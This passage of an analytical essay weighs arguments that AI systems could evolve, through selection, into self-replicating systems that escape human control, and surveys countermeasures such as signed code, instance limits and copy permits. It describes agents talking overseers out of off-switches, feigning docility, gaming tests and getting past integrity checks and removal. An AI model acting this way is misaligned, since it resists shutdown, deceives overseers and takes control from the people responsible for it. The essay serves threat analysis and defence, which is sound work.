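The idea is almost as old as the theory of evolution. *The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, traces it to the novelist Samuel Butler, who predicted in 1863 that machines would one day rule the world. Many early predictions assumed that evolution always leads towards greater intelligence. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) starts instead from Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection.

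In his version, companies and governments copy the programs because of competition, so no program has to escape or copy itself without permission. In a story he describes as speculative, companies give AI agents broad goals and side-constraints, which are rules that an agent must respect while it pursues a goal. A careful company might use the rule "don't break the law", and a less careful one "don't get caught breaking the law". An agent under the looser rule has more options, so it generally gets better results, and rival companies copy it or lose business.

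Oversight weakens at the same time. After months without an error, companies stop checking the agents' work to save money. They give agents vaguer goals, access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Some agents persuade their overseers that having an off-switch makes an agent less reliable, while others become hard to switch off because power grids or financial systems depend on them. Eventually AI systems develop their own successors, making up to thousands of modifications an hour, and people lose influence over what those successors are like.

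Hendrycks calls the traits that succeed in this competition selfish. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, defines selfish traits as those that expand AI systems' influence at the expense of humans. An AI system can therefore be selfish in this sense without having any motives. One that helps people build a successor that is more intelligent but harder to understand counts as selfish, because it reduces people's control.

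Living things sometimes evolve to help one another, usually because they are related or because the favour is likely to be returned. Hendrycks argues that these mechanisms may fail between advanced AI and humans. He also argues that one responsible developer would not be enough, because others would build less altruistic agents, and these would outcompete the altruistic ones.

### Escape from the breeder

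Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, are more worried about AI systems that reproduce without human control than about systems that people breed. They consider catastrophe less likely while people control the breeding, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*. In the ecosystem scenario, where people don't control reproduction, they argue that selfish replication reliably leads to cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems. They cite Tierra, where parasites evolved although nobody had rewarded parasitism.

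They expect developers to weaken their own control by selecting for cognitive ability, possibly well before AI matches human intelligence. In a passage Boudry quotes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, they suggest that the point at which AI can evolve towards greater complexity may matter more than the point at which it equals people.

The two versions need different evidence. Tests in which agents copy themselves provide little evidence about Hendrycks's version, since companies would make the copies anyway. A competitive market isn't enough for an ecosystem scenario if people still decide which systems to copy.

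### Degrees of Darwinian evolution

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that these are minimal. They use an account by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2009), who treats Darwinian evolution as a matter of degree. A population is a clearer case if:

- it has plenty of variation, and offspring copy their parents accurately but not perfectly;
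- success depends on an individual's own features more than on luck;
- small changes generally have small effects on fitness;
- some parts specialise in reproduction, as egg and sperm cells do.

Most animal populations are clear cases. Empires are marginal because, although some grow faster than others, they don't reproduce in any well-defined way. Boudry and Friederich also consider most computer viruses marginal, because they multiply without varying.

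AI development differs from the clear cases. Developers borrow ideas from competitors, so a new model has many "parents". They can also redesign a system from scratch instead of changing it a little at a time. Most importantly, people with some understanding of the system choose which changes to try and which results to keep.

Borrowing and redesign make AI an unusual case, but they don't make selection weak, as the spread of antibiotic resistance between bacteria shows. People choose which AI systems are kept, and that is the difference that matters for control.

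### What selection acts on

The technology researcher Eric Drexler questions whether whole AI systems are under selection at all. In *The Resource Frame* (2026), he contrasts them with animals, whose features all exist because whole organisms survived and reproduced. In AI development, selection acts on parts of the process:

- training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its errors on a set of tasks;
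- researchers keep the network designs that learn efficiently;
- they keep the training methods and data that produce useful behaviour.

None of these steps rewards a system for keeping itself running. An animal that dies before reproducing leaves no descendants, but a poor intermediate version of a model still contributes to later versions because training continues from it. Many products also combine dozens of models that start up for one task and then stop, so there is no lasting individual for selection to preserve.

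In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry uses this to argue that current AI systems have no stake in their own copying. A moth's deceptive wing pattern helps the moth survive, so the genes for it become more common, but a language model gains no extra copies by misleading a user. He concludes that such a model only appears to deceive, because it has learned from text in which people deceive one another.

This describes training well, but a model's behaviour can still affect its future. Developers decide which models to keep and how to train the next ones partly based on how people respond to the current ones. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, analyses selection at the level of "cognitive patterns", meaning ways of reasoning that might gain influence when people use a model. In its example, a coding agent's reward depends on the tests it passes and a score from another model. Training could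 favour any way of reasoning that earned high rewards, including one that exploited gaps in the tests, even though no whole system was competing to survive.

Drexler claims that survival drives don't arise by default in AI systems, though he doesn't deny that these systems can pursue goals or that some could be built to preserve themselves. He expects selection to produce systems that please people, perhaps with disastrous effects on human judgement and independence.

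His argument is also much weaker once an agent spreads by copying itself. Its weights, notes and tools would then survive or disappear together, much as an animal's organs do. If several such lineages differed, selection would act on whole systems. The argument therefore works better against Hendrycks than against Müller, Steels and Szathmáry.

### Domestication

Dogs meet all of Lewontin's conditions, yet people have bred many of them to be obedient and gentle. Owners often kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich use this example to argue that Hendrycks relies on two meanings of natural selection. He shows that AI will undergo selection in a broad sense that includes breeding, then predicts selfishness from what happens in the wild, where nobody chooses the parents. Hendrycks deliberately set aside the distinction between natural and artificial selection because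 it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree about the biology but argue that the distinction is essential for predicting which traits will evolve.

They count a population as domesticated if people control its reproduction. AI systems have met this standard so far. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by spreading varied copies of itself and letting them compete. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents rewrite their own code, depends on tests that people chose. Boudry points out that these are mainly two sets of programming problems, SWE-bench and Polyglot.

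Domesticated animals and AI systems can still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how effectively they kill. Domestication is also a matter of degree. Most house cats choose their own mates, so biologists often regard them as only partly domesticated.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry object that the comparison assumes central control. In passages that Boudry quotes, they note that anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model. A company may select for obedience, but a social media platform might then select the model's variants for holding people's attention, and criminals might select them for getting past filters. Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of farmers and dog owners created today's crops and dog breeds without a central plan, and their different preferences produced a variety of results.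 He thinks such variety makes AI less likely to converge on a single selfish type.

His reply works only if the breeders' preferences differ on the trait that matters. Companies may want AI agents for very different jobs, but nearly all of them want profit. If agents with looser rules earn more, companies in every industry might choose them, even though none of them set out to breed a selfish agent. Such choices would be what Darwin called unconscious selection, in which people favour certain animals and change the breed without meaning to. Boudry and Friederich explain that he distinguished this from methodical selection, in which breeders aim for a particular result, but Hendrycks's argument requires only the unconscious kind.

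### Does competition reward breaking the rules?

Competition has made some dangerous technologies safer. Boudry and Friederich give the example of air travel, where passengers avoid airlines they think are unsafe and regulators investigate accidents. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although early critics had expected competition to erode its standards.

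A simple calculation shows when the same would be true of AI agents. Suppose an agent gains $10 each time it breaks a rule undetected and costs its owner $100 each time someone catches it. If p is the chance of being caught, breaking the rule pays on average only if

10(1 − p) > 100p

which means that p must be less than 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. Above that, companies do better with an agent that follows the rules. Hendrycks is therefore right that looser agents have more options, but whether they win depends on how often people catch them and what happens then.

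Catching them may be harder than investigating a plane crash. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI has far more uses than a nuclear reactor, so regulators can't list all the ways it might fail, and that its inner workings are much less transparent. But they see no reason why either difference would favour selfishness, because they expect developers and regulators to test AI systems against many criteria. If those tests miss a profitable kind of rule-breaking, however, selection will favour it, because p will be close to zero.

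### What breeders cannot see

Breeders who judge AI systems by their behaviour can also miss rare catastrophic failures, as Müller and colleagues warn in their July 2026 reply. Suppose a model fails badly once in 10,000 uses. A test of 1,000 uses has a 90 per cent chance of missing the failure (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰), but a million uses would produce about 100 failures. Testers would need about 30,000 uses to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one. Running that many tests is feasible for a chatbot's answers but not for a task that takes an agent a week, and it wouldn't help with a failure that happens only in circumstances the testers didn't think of.

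Boudry replies that this was true of all breeding until recently. People bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. The precedent is only partly reassuring, because Boudry and Friederich themselves mention that breeders sometimes produced poisonous potatoes by accidentally reactivating a dormant gene. An AI system that fails by copying itself might also be much harder to withdraw than a bad crop variety, which a farmer could stop planting.

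### Ability and control

Chess programs are Boudry's main evidence that greater ability doesn't make AI harder to control. People have improved them for decades, and they now easily beat the best human players, but they are no harder to switch off. He argues that a desire for survival or dominance must come from programmers or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

A chess program, however, can only choose moves. An agent that writes software and manages computers may acquire skills that would also help it avoid control. Müller and colleagues describe a trade-off between a system's usefulness and its controllability. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says that selection for intelligence will make AI systems both more able and more likely to deceive people.

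The Price equation shows exactly what the two sides disagree about. Let a be a model's ability and c its controllability, both measured in standard deviations from the average. Suppose developers decide how many successors each model has by the rule

w = 1 + αa + βc

where α is the weight they give to ability and β the weight they give to controllability. If successors inherit both traits, the average controllability changes in one generation by

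Δc̄ = αρ + β

where ρ is the correlation between ability and controllability. If ρ is zero, as the chess example suggests, selection for ability has no effect on control. If ρ is −0.3, controllability falls unless β is more than 0.3 times α. Developers would then have to select for control as well as ability just to stay where they were.

They also have to rely on tests. If the correlation between test results and true controllability is r, the equation becomes

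Δc̄ = αρ + βr

If r were 0.5, developers would have to give controllability twice as much weight, or 0.6 times α. Boudry argues that this weight is already large, because customers and regulators want obedient systems and companies retrain models that misbehave. He cites a claim that competing companies' models have scored increasingly well on alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as people intend. Those scores support his argument only to the extent that r is high.

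### Deception without a deceiver

Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish AI system that understood how people were selecting it might undermine its own domestication by pretending to be docile. But they consider this a circular explanation of how selfishness evolves, because the system would already have to be selfish. To count as evolution, the deception would also have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it, and they know of no compelling reason to expect that.

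Charles Ofria's Avida programs are a counterexample to the charge of circularity, since they evolved to defeat his test without any motives to hide. However, Ofria noticed the problem and eventually fixed it, which supports the point that developers respond to such problems. AI developers would have to do the same with systems whose behaviour is far harder to measure than a copying rate.

### Would successful replicators harm people?

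According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that AI could harm people without any special cause, because the two use some of the same resources and an efficient self-replicating system will sooner or later divert something people need to survive. The Brighter Side of News reports that they compare such systems to cyanobacteria, microbes whose photosynthesis filled the atmosphere with oxygen and made much of the planet hostile to earlier forms of life without intending to.

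Replicators and people share a need for resources, but this could lead to disaster only if the replicators became enormously numerous or took over something vital. People would hardly miss the computing power of even two million infected TV boxes.

As biological precedents for the opposing view, Boudry points out that parasites almost never wipe out their hosts and that viruses often become less lethal over time. But an AI replicator's hosts are machines, so it could steal money or disrupt hospitals without losing any hosts, unless the harm cut off its electricity or provoked people into removing it.

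Domesticated AI systems can also cause harm, and whether that counts as selfishness is partly a matter of definition. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry consider a system manipulative if it exploits people's desire for affection. Boudry would blame the company that designed it to hold people's attention, as he would blame a tobacco company for an addictive cigarette. The distinction affects who is held responsible, but users could suffer the same harm either way.

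### Could people reverse the outcome?

Hendrycks expects AI systems to become difficult to switch off because people will depend on them. Doing so might shut down a power grid or leave a company unable to compete. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry add that imperfect removal can select for resistance to removal. Boudry agrees that replicators evolving in the wild would probably be very hard to eliminate, but does not think this would be a catastrophe.

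He mainly compares AI replicators to malware. Attackers and defenders have been adapting to one another for decades, and neither has won permanently. He expects the same with AI replicators, especially if defenders have obedient AI systems to help find them. He thinks the threat would be existential only if a replicator improved itself too quickly for anyone to respond, which he considers very implausible.

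The history of malware is weaker evidence than it seems. People wrote nearly all the important changes in viruses and worms, so that history shows that defenders can keep up with human authors, but not how they would fare against software that improved itself. Boudry also acknowledges an exception in the biological record, since humans drove many large animals to extinction. He replies that those animals faced a uniquely intelligent competitor, whereas escaped AI systems would have to compete with domesticated ones. That assumes the domesticated systems would be at least roughly as capable and that people could deploy them in time.

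Müller and colleagues cite tests in which AI agents copied themselves, including by exploiting weaknesses in other machines. In April 2026, according to The Brighter Side of News, they still described known agents as incapable of full self-replication. The newer tests make escape from human control more plausible, but in the main trials researchers told the agents to copy themselves, and nobody tried to remove the copies.

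It is uncertain how long escaped software would take to evolve selfishness. Boudry refers to thousands of generations in one essay and millions in a later one. At the pace of Palisade's four-country chain, a thousand generations would take about five weeks and a million would take more than a century. Neither Boudry nor his opponents have measured which figure is closer to the truth.

Boudry and Friederich suggest that intelligent systems outside human control could plan their own evolution, choosing traits by their own criteria. Blind selection might then not be the main influence on those traits, which would weaken the evolutionary argument. But selection would continue if many lineages planned their evolution, because those whose plans led to more copies would become more common, whatever the plans were meant to achieve.

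### The dispute over precaution

Both sides consider freely evolving replicators dangerous. Boudry and Friederich write that superintelligent AI systems competing in this way could pose a grave danger to human societies. Boudry even finds it plausible that someone will eventually release self-replicating AI, by accident or on purpose, and he supports a ban on releasing it. The two sides disagree mostly about how close this is and how much people should give up to prevent it.

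Müller, Steels and Szathmáry asked in their original article whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had long evolved in wild animals, while people have controlled AI throughout its history. Müller and colleagues replied that he had misread the comparison, and that they meant people knew how new animal diseases could reach humans and could have reduced the risk through stricter regulation. Boudry doubts that anyone had identified every route, and expects it to be just as hard to predict which escaped AI systems will cause trouble.

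Müller and colleagues also invoke the precautionary principle from the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They argue that because some experts believe AI could lead to the collapse of society, people must plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion.

Boudry thinks people who apply this principle count the risks of a new technology but ignore the harm of going without it. He blames the principle for opposition to nuclear power, which he says led to tens of thousands of early deaths from fossil-fuel pollution. He also blames it for European countries' suspension of the AstraZeneca vaccine over blood clots, although COVID-19 caused far more clots. He does mention a narrower alternative from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, an "anti-catastrophe principle"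 for risks that are severe and irreversible.

The Rio wording partly answers his objection, because it covers only cost-effective measures. Müller and colleagues go further and call planning for the worst case the only acceptable response, which leaves no room to weigh costs. The difference matters little for a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, which both sides support and which would sacrifice few obvious benefits. It matters much more for complete, centralised control of AI reproduction, which Müller, Steels and Szathmáry recommend. Such control could restrict ordinary copying of open-weight models by people who don't intend to create a replicator.

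### What would test the premises

Most of the argument is empirical, although the conflict with human interests also depends on which interests people think matter. The table lists observations that would help settle each premise.

| Premise | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems will meet the conditions for evolution | Inherited differences repeatedly lead to more copies | Every copy starts from the same files, or success depends mainly on luck |
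| Selection will favour survival and taking resources | Agents with looser rules win more work in trials with realistic penalties, or controllability falls as developers select for ability | Rule-following agents win, or controllability holds steady on new tests that developers didn't use for selection |
| These traits will conflict with human interests | Successful lineages take computing power, money or services that people need | Successful lineages spread by being useful, or use only spare capacity |
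| People will be unable to reverse the outcome | Populations on a closed network adapt and recover after repeated removal, or organisations can't function when they switch their agents off | Removal eliminates every variant, and organisations can return to working without agents |

Rana and Singh propose that developers keep records of AI agents' prompts, memories, tools and model changes. Researchers could start with these records, which would show what each version inherited, but they would also need to count each version's successors and find out who decided to make them. If people made those decisions, they were breeding the agents, even if they hadn't noticed which traits they were favouring.

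Developers could estimate the correlation between ability and controllability by testing many models for both. They would need to compare models with similar safety training, because the most capable models often receive more of it, which could hide a negative correlation.

Irreversibility is the hardest premise to test. Researchers can release replicators on a closed network and try to remove them, but if they fail, they can always switch off the whole network. They can't do that with the internet, or with an economy that has come to depend on AI agents.

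## Preventing uncontrolled replication and evolution

The best time to control a replicator is before it reaches the internet, because nobody can rehearse removing one from the whole network. Designers can try to make it unable to copy itself, unable to pass on changes, or unable to do either without their help. Müller and colleagues propose restricting replication, treating variants of AI models as genetic material, and changing which traits selection favors. Engineers worked on the same problem decades earlier for self-replicating factories and molecular machines, often in more detail.

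### Restricting copying

An agent can't copy itself without access to its own weights, which is why Claude Opus 4.6 installed Qwen instead in Palisade's tests. An operator can also limit how much data leaves the machines that hold the weights. The limit can be low because text responses contain very little data. With a cap of 10 gigabytes a day, a terabyte of weights would take 100 days to leave, which gives staff time to notice. The cap would also slow down researchers with a good reason to move the weights.

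Securing the weights doesn't stop an API-based replicator, because it doesn't need to copy them. The operator has to control who can start new instances instead. The agents in the Shanghai AI Laboratory's test could escape removal only because they had permission to create a separate deployment. A limit on the whole cluster would have stopped them. However, some useful agents split large jobs among helpers, which would then need approval or have to fit within a quota.

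Companies that rent out computing power can check who their customers are and how they pay. These checks would hamper an agent that has to rent its own hosts, but would also cause some delay and loss of privacy for other customers. They wouldn't affect a worm on hijacked machines, and an agent with stolen login details might pass as a legitimate customer.

### Blocking inherited change

In 1999 the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, co-sponsored a workshop on rules for machines that build things molecule by molecule. The resulting guidelines discourage evolution in self-replicating manufacturing systems and require replicated information to be error-free. They also recommend that a device carrying the instructions for its own manufacture encrypt them "such that any replication error will randomize its blueprint".

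With a suitable form of encryption, one wrong symbol scrambles the entire blueprint when the device decrypts it, so the device can't build anything that works. Every mutation is then fatal, as it is for the isolated replicators that LaBar and colleagues describe, and natural selection has no variants to act on. Without encryption, a small copying error makes only a small change to the blueprint, and a few such changes may be useful. Accurate copying would keep failures rare. At one uncorrected error per 10¹⁵ bits, only about one in 2,300 copies of a 54-gigabyte file would fail.

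The rule guards against accidents but not against an intelligent replicator, because a device must decrypt its blueprint to use it. An AI agent that found the key could decrypt the file, edit it and encrypt it again.

A digital signature avoids this weakness. The developer uses a secret key to compute a signature from the contents of a file, and a host checks it with a matching public key, which cannot produce new signatures. A copy can therefore include everything a host needs to verify the file, but it cannot sign a modified version of itself. Hosts can repeat the check while the program runs to detect later changes.

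The host has to perform this check, since an agent that can edit its own code could delete a check inside it, although a worm that has taken full control of a machine could turn off the machine's checks too. Signatures must also cover everything that affects the next copy's behaviour. If they cover only the weights and the harness, an agent can still pass on altered notes.

Blocking inheritance means giving up its benefits. If agents improve by reading their predecessors' notes, as they did in Anthropic's experiment, a strict signature rule would require someone to review and sign the notes before each new generation could use them. Signatures also do not stop copying, so an unaltered worm with a valid signature would spread just as fast as before.

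### Keeping replicators dependent

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the report of a NASA study from the summer of 1980, proposed a self-replicating factory on the Moon. A 100-ton "seed" would mine local materials and grow into a factory that could build copies of itself, which could do the same. People on Earth would control the factories and could improve the design of each new one.

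The study also raised the question of whether people could switch such a system off. That depends largely on what the factories still need from outside. The study's engineers aimed for closure, meaning the system could supply all its own materials, parts and assembly techniques. Each outside need they eliminated would make the factory cheaper to run, but it would also leave people with one less thing they could withhold to stop it.

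*Management and Control of Self-Replicating Systems* (von Tiesenhausen, 1982), a follow-up by a NASA engineer, describes a system that manages a field of identical factories. The system would stop the field's growth once it reached the planned capacity, reprogram factories with copying errors, and distribute electricity from a central supply, all of which would help people keep control. But each factory's basic responsibility would be to keep itself fully working in all foreseeable circumstances, and this would normally override any other requirement. Unless the designers made an exception, a factory might respond to a shutdown as it would to a fault, by trying to repair it.

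The computer scientist Ralph Merkle proposed leaving the instructions out of the replicator, a design that Freitas and Merkle (2004) call the broadcast architecture in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. A central computer holds the plans and sends instructions to many simple constructors, which carry them out as they arrive. According to Freitas and Merkle, the constructors can barely interpret a command such as moving an arm by one nanometre. If the broadcast stops, they can't build anything, including more constructors.

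In von Neumann's terms, the offspring no longer receives a tape. The design limits inheritance as well as independence, because every generation works from the same central plan, and a fault in one constructor does not alter that plan. Freitas and Merkle compare it to a living cell, whose nucleus sends chemical messages to as many as ten million ribosomes, the structures that make proteins. Keeping the plan central also makes the constructors smaller and lets the operator switch them all to a new product at once, but a fault at the centre stops them all.

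An API-based replicator resembles this design because it depends on a model that runs elsewhere. But it carries its own instructions and may be able to switch to another provider, so it is much less dependent than Merkle's constructors. Conficker kept spreading after its creators lost control of it, which shows why a replicator has to depend on something external to copy itself.

Someone who took over a legitimate central computer would control every machine that obeyed it, much as a criminal directs a botnet from one server. *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006), a later version of the guidelines, therefore suggests encrypting the broadcast instructions.

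Designers can also make replicators depend on a material that their surroundings lack, which Freitas and Merkle call the vitamin architecture. *To evolve or not to evolve* (Ellery and Eiben, 2019) suggests using sodium and chlorine for self-replicating machines on the Moon, where both are scarce. People on Earth could then stop further replication by withholding supplies.

Software has no exact equivalent, because any file a program needs can easily be copied with it. A physical chip with a secret key inside it would come closer. If a developer encrypted a model so that only machines with such chips could run it, a stolen copy would be useless elsewhere unless someone extracted the key or obtained the decrypted weights. The developer's customers could also run the model only on those machines.

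Many jobs don't require a replicator. Jacobstein points out that a factory of specialised molecular tools could make products in quantity even if none of the tools could reproduce. Similarly, a company that needs a thousand AI agents can start them with an ordinary scheduling program, without giving any agent the power to start another.

### A central place to reproduce

*Robot Evolution* (Eiben, Ellers and colleagues, 2021) proposes a reproduction centre for robots that evolve. Robots would work in the outside world, but only the centre could build new ones, using 3D printers and automated assembly. Its staff could count the robots, limit how many were built each day, test new ones before release, and stop reproduction with a kill switch. They could also inspect a robot's digital plan and destroy it before the centre built the robot.

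The daily limit caps the population. If the centre builds at most ten robots a day and each lasts 100 days, there can never be more than 1,000, however well adapted they are. But the robots can still evolve, because some designs may have more descendants than others. Eiben and colleagues distinguish the risk of uncontrolled multiplication from the risk that robots evolve harmful ways of doing their assigned task, such as cutting up car tires because they need rubber. The limit addresses only multiplication. Preventing harmful behaviour depends on the safety tests, and robots could evolve to pass the tests without becoming safe, as Ofria's programs did in Avida.

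The paper considers several ways in which evolving robots might escape control. They might find a way to reproduce outside the centre, which the paper describes as very unlikely, or stop sending the data that people use to monitor them. They might also evolve features that people find lovable, such as big eyes or appealing sounds, so that someone hesitates to use the kill switch. These features could evolve without any planning by the robots if people were slower to switch off the appealing ones. Some people might also see the robots as a form of life and object to the kill switch on moral grounds.

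A developer could run a similar centre for AI agents by having a single service create every instance. This rule would be harder to enforce for agents than for robots, because a robot needs motors, batteries and an assembly line to reproduce, while an agent with access to its own files may need only another computer.

### Expiry dates and copy limits

The Foresight guidelines also recommend programming termination dates into devices. If every copy inherits the founder's expiry date, the whole lineage should end on the same day. But if each copy expires 30 days after its own creation, the lineage can continue indefinitely as long as copies reproduce before they expire.

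Even a termination date shared by all copies may come too late. At 28 hours per doubling, Anthropic's fastest estimate for cheap devices, a lineage could double 25 times in 30 days. One copy would become more than 33 million if there were enough hosts and nobody removed any copies.

An expiry date also selects strongly for copies that ignore it. If one copy in 100,000 has lost the date through a heritable error, that copy will be the entire population once the others expire. The Foresight encryption rule would help, because an error in the date would ruin the rest of the blueprint. Neither the expiry date nor the encryption would help if an agent could rewrite its own files, or if the program relied on a host whose clock was wrong.

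A limit on generations works in a similar way. If each copy may make three others, and a counter that falls by one each generation stops the lineage after five generations, the lineage can contain at most 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364 copies, counting the founder. As with an expiry date, this holds only while every copy passes on the counter correctly. The main drawback of both measures is that they also stop copies that are still doing useful work.

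### Why a limit on each agent may not be enough

Without the generation counter, a limit of three copies per agent would hardly restrict the population. The tenth generation alone could have 59,049 members even if every agent obeyed the limit. A limit on each agent's computing power has the same flaw, because total use grows with the number of agents.

Rare failures also add up across a large population. Suppose an agent has a one-in-10,000 chance each day of starting a copy outside its authorised environment. A single agent would do this about once in 27 years, so a month-long test would almost certainly miss it. A population of 100,000 such agents would produce about ten unauthorised copies a day. Cadotte makes the general point that a population can exceed a collective limit even if each agent in it passes every safety check.

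A shared allowance comes closer to limiting the population. If the founder starts with 100 permits, each agent must use up one permit per copy and divide the rest between itself and the new copy. Each copy reduces the lineage's total by one, so the lineage can never make more than 100 copies, whichever agents do the copying.

But a digital permit is data, and an agent that copies its files copies its permits too. The scheme therefore needs a register outside the agents to record which permits they have used, and hosts that won't start a copy without a valid permit. The register is another central service that can fail, and it can't prevent copies from running on hosts that don't check it.

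### Open weights and deliberate release

Someone who releases a replicator on purpose can leave out any safeguard built into its design. Open weights cause a similar problem, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer's controls.

| Measure | Main cost | Does it work with open weights? | Does it work against deliberate release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securing weights | Slower research and expensive security | No | Only if the releaser can't get the weights |
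| Limits on new instances | Agents can't freely start helpers | Only on machines whose operators enforce them | Not on hijacked machines |
| Checks by computing providers | Delay and less privacy for customers | Yes, for rented machines | Partly, but not on hijacked machines |
| Signed code and integrity checks | Every change needs approval | Only on hosts that check | Only on hosts that check and that the replicator doesn't control |
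| Encrypted blueprint | Copies with errors fail | No, since users can store the model in another form | No |
| Broadcast instructions or central reproduction | A fault at the centre stops everything | No, since users can run and copy the model themselves | No, unless the releaser keeps the dependence |
| Expiry dates and copy limits | Useful copies stop too | No, since users can remove them | No |

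Hosts and computing providers offer the most lasting protection because the person who releases a replicator doesn't choose their rules. But the neglected routers and TV boxes that worms exploit are the least likely to check signatures.

Freitas and Merkle call a replicator "inherently safe" if its design prevents it from surviving mutation or evolving, and if it doesn't compete with living things for resources. They think designers could make the chance of failure as low as they liked by combining dozens of safeguards. That is reasonable for accidents if the safeguards fail independently. Ten safeguards that each fail once in 100 cases would all fail together once in 10²⁰ cases. But an adversary could remove all ten at once, and Jacobstein acknowledges that a sophisticated and determined adversary could get around most such controls.

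Freitas and Merkle therefore want national and international law to prohibit replicators that are not inherently safe. The Foresight Institute guidelines express more doubt about bans. They argue that a 99.99 per cent effective ban would leave development to the 0.01 per cent who evaded it, and that overly strict rules could drive research underground.

This argument is strongest when R is well above 1, because a single founder then has a good chance of starting a lasting lineage, and preventing 99 releases out of 100 still leaves a serious risk. The ban does much more good if R is below 1 and the replicator needs a rare heritable change to spread, because each release the ban prevents is one less chance for that change to appear.

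Voluntary rules can also work among people who want to cooperate. The Foresight guidelines cite the US National Institutes of Health's rules on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different sources. Privately funded researchers kept submitting their plans for review although they didn't have to, and the institutes gradually relaxed the rules. The physicist Freeman Dyson, whom Freitas and Merkle quote, thought the Foresight guidelines were slightly too cautious but expected people to relax them in the same way. Voluntary rules would do little to stop someone who wanted to release a worm.

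### Thresholds for evolvability

Rana and Singh want developers to add an "evolvability risk assessment" to existing safety checks and to base release decisions on the result. The assessment would look for the five properties that together could turn a system into a lineage. In July 2026 they proposed these conditions for release:

- The agent cannot obtain cloud computing by itself or deploy itself without supervision.
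- Developers sign each variant of the agent and can revoke the signature.
- The agent runs in an isolated environment.
- An independent system logs its high-risk uses of tools.
- The agent passes shutdown tests that its developers specified in advance, including under conditions unlike those it was trained on.

Developers of high-impact agents would also have to keep records of each lineage, including prompts, memories, tools, adapters (small files that modify a model's behaviour), merged models, and the reward models used in training.

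The proposal goes beyond the usual question of how capable a single model is to cover copying, inheritance and independence. Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds, but most of their conditions are yes-or-no rules. They don't state how much variation a system may pass on, or how strongly selection may act, before regulators should step in. A commercial agent that starts helpers, keeps notes, competes for customers and uses a web browser might show all five properties even though its operator could still stop it at any time.

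Regulators could also run tests on a closed network to measure R, the average number of unapproved copies an agent makes before removal. They could measure what share of the agent's changes reach the next copy, and whether those changes affect how many further copies it makes. An R well below 1 for every variant would be reassuring, but only for the conditions tested.

Rana and Singh support their case with Continual Harness, a system in which an agent revises its own prompt, memory and skills during one uninterrupted run. This is good evidence that an agent's changes can persist and accumulate, but not evidence of a lineage, because an agent can change in this way without copying itself.

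### Company rules and European law

By mid-2025, companies and regulators had mostly stopped treating self-replication as a threshold in its own right. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, included the ability to survive and replicate outside the company's control in its two highest levels of risk from autonomy. OpenAI would not release a model at the lower level and would stop developing one at the higher. In April 2025, it moved autonomous replication to a list of research topics that had no fixed safeguards.

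Anthropic made a similar change in October 2024. Its original policy treated autonomous replication as a threshold for stricter safeguards. The revised policy replaced that threshold with a checkpoint for autonomous abilities. A model that reached the checkpoint would receive further testing but would not automatically need stricter safeguards.

Google DeepMind's May 2024 framework had the most explicit threshold, which applied to a model that could acquire resources and use them to run and sustain copies of itself on rented hardware. The February 2025 version omitted this threshold but covered related abilities, such as automating AI research and evading oversight.

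The European Union's AI Act of 2024 mentions models that make copies of themselves among the possible sources of systemic risk. The accompanying voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, lists self-replication among the capabilities that developers should consider when they assess risks such as loss of control. It does not set a level at which replication alone triggers particular measures. Developers define their own risk levels, and if they judge a risk unacceptable, they must reduce it or keep the model off the market. Both documents may be revised.

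Pan and colleagues found in March 2025 that some open-weight models could already copy themselves to a prepared machine when told to, so a threshold based on copying alone would come too late for those models. A more useful threshold would depend on whether a model could find its own hosts, keep its copies running despite attempts to remove them, and produce copies that could do the same.

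## Stopping programs that are already spreading

Thresholds won't catch every dangerous model in time, and someone may release a replicator on purpose, so defenders also need a way to stop copies that are already spreading. They first have to find out whether any copies are spreading. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) wrote that AI agents had already broken into other people's systems and broken out of their own, but that full escape was still hypothetical. After a breakout, a company can still stop its agents by switching off the machines that run their model. Once working copies of the model run on other people's machines, the response takes six steps, and no single organisation can carry out all of them.

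| Step | Who has to act | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the spread | Internet providers, security companies and owners of large networks | Look for unusual traffic and break-in attempts |
| Identify the copies | Security researchers, model providers and cloud companies | Analyse a captured copy and find what all the copies share |
| Slow transmission | Internet providers, model providers and cloud companies | Block the replicator's traffic and suspend its accounts |
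| Remove the copies | Owners of infected machines, with help from internet providers | Delete the program, or reset or replace the machine |
| Close the route of reinfection | Manufacturers, then owners | Write and install a fix, and change weak passwords |
| Confirm that none remain | Researchers and national cybersecurity agencies | Keep searching after the last known copy has gone |

### Signs that an AI replicator leaves

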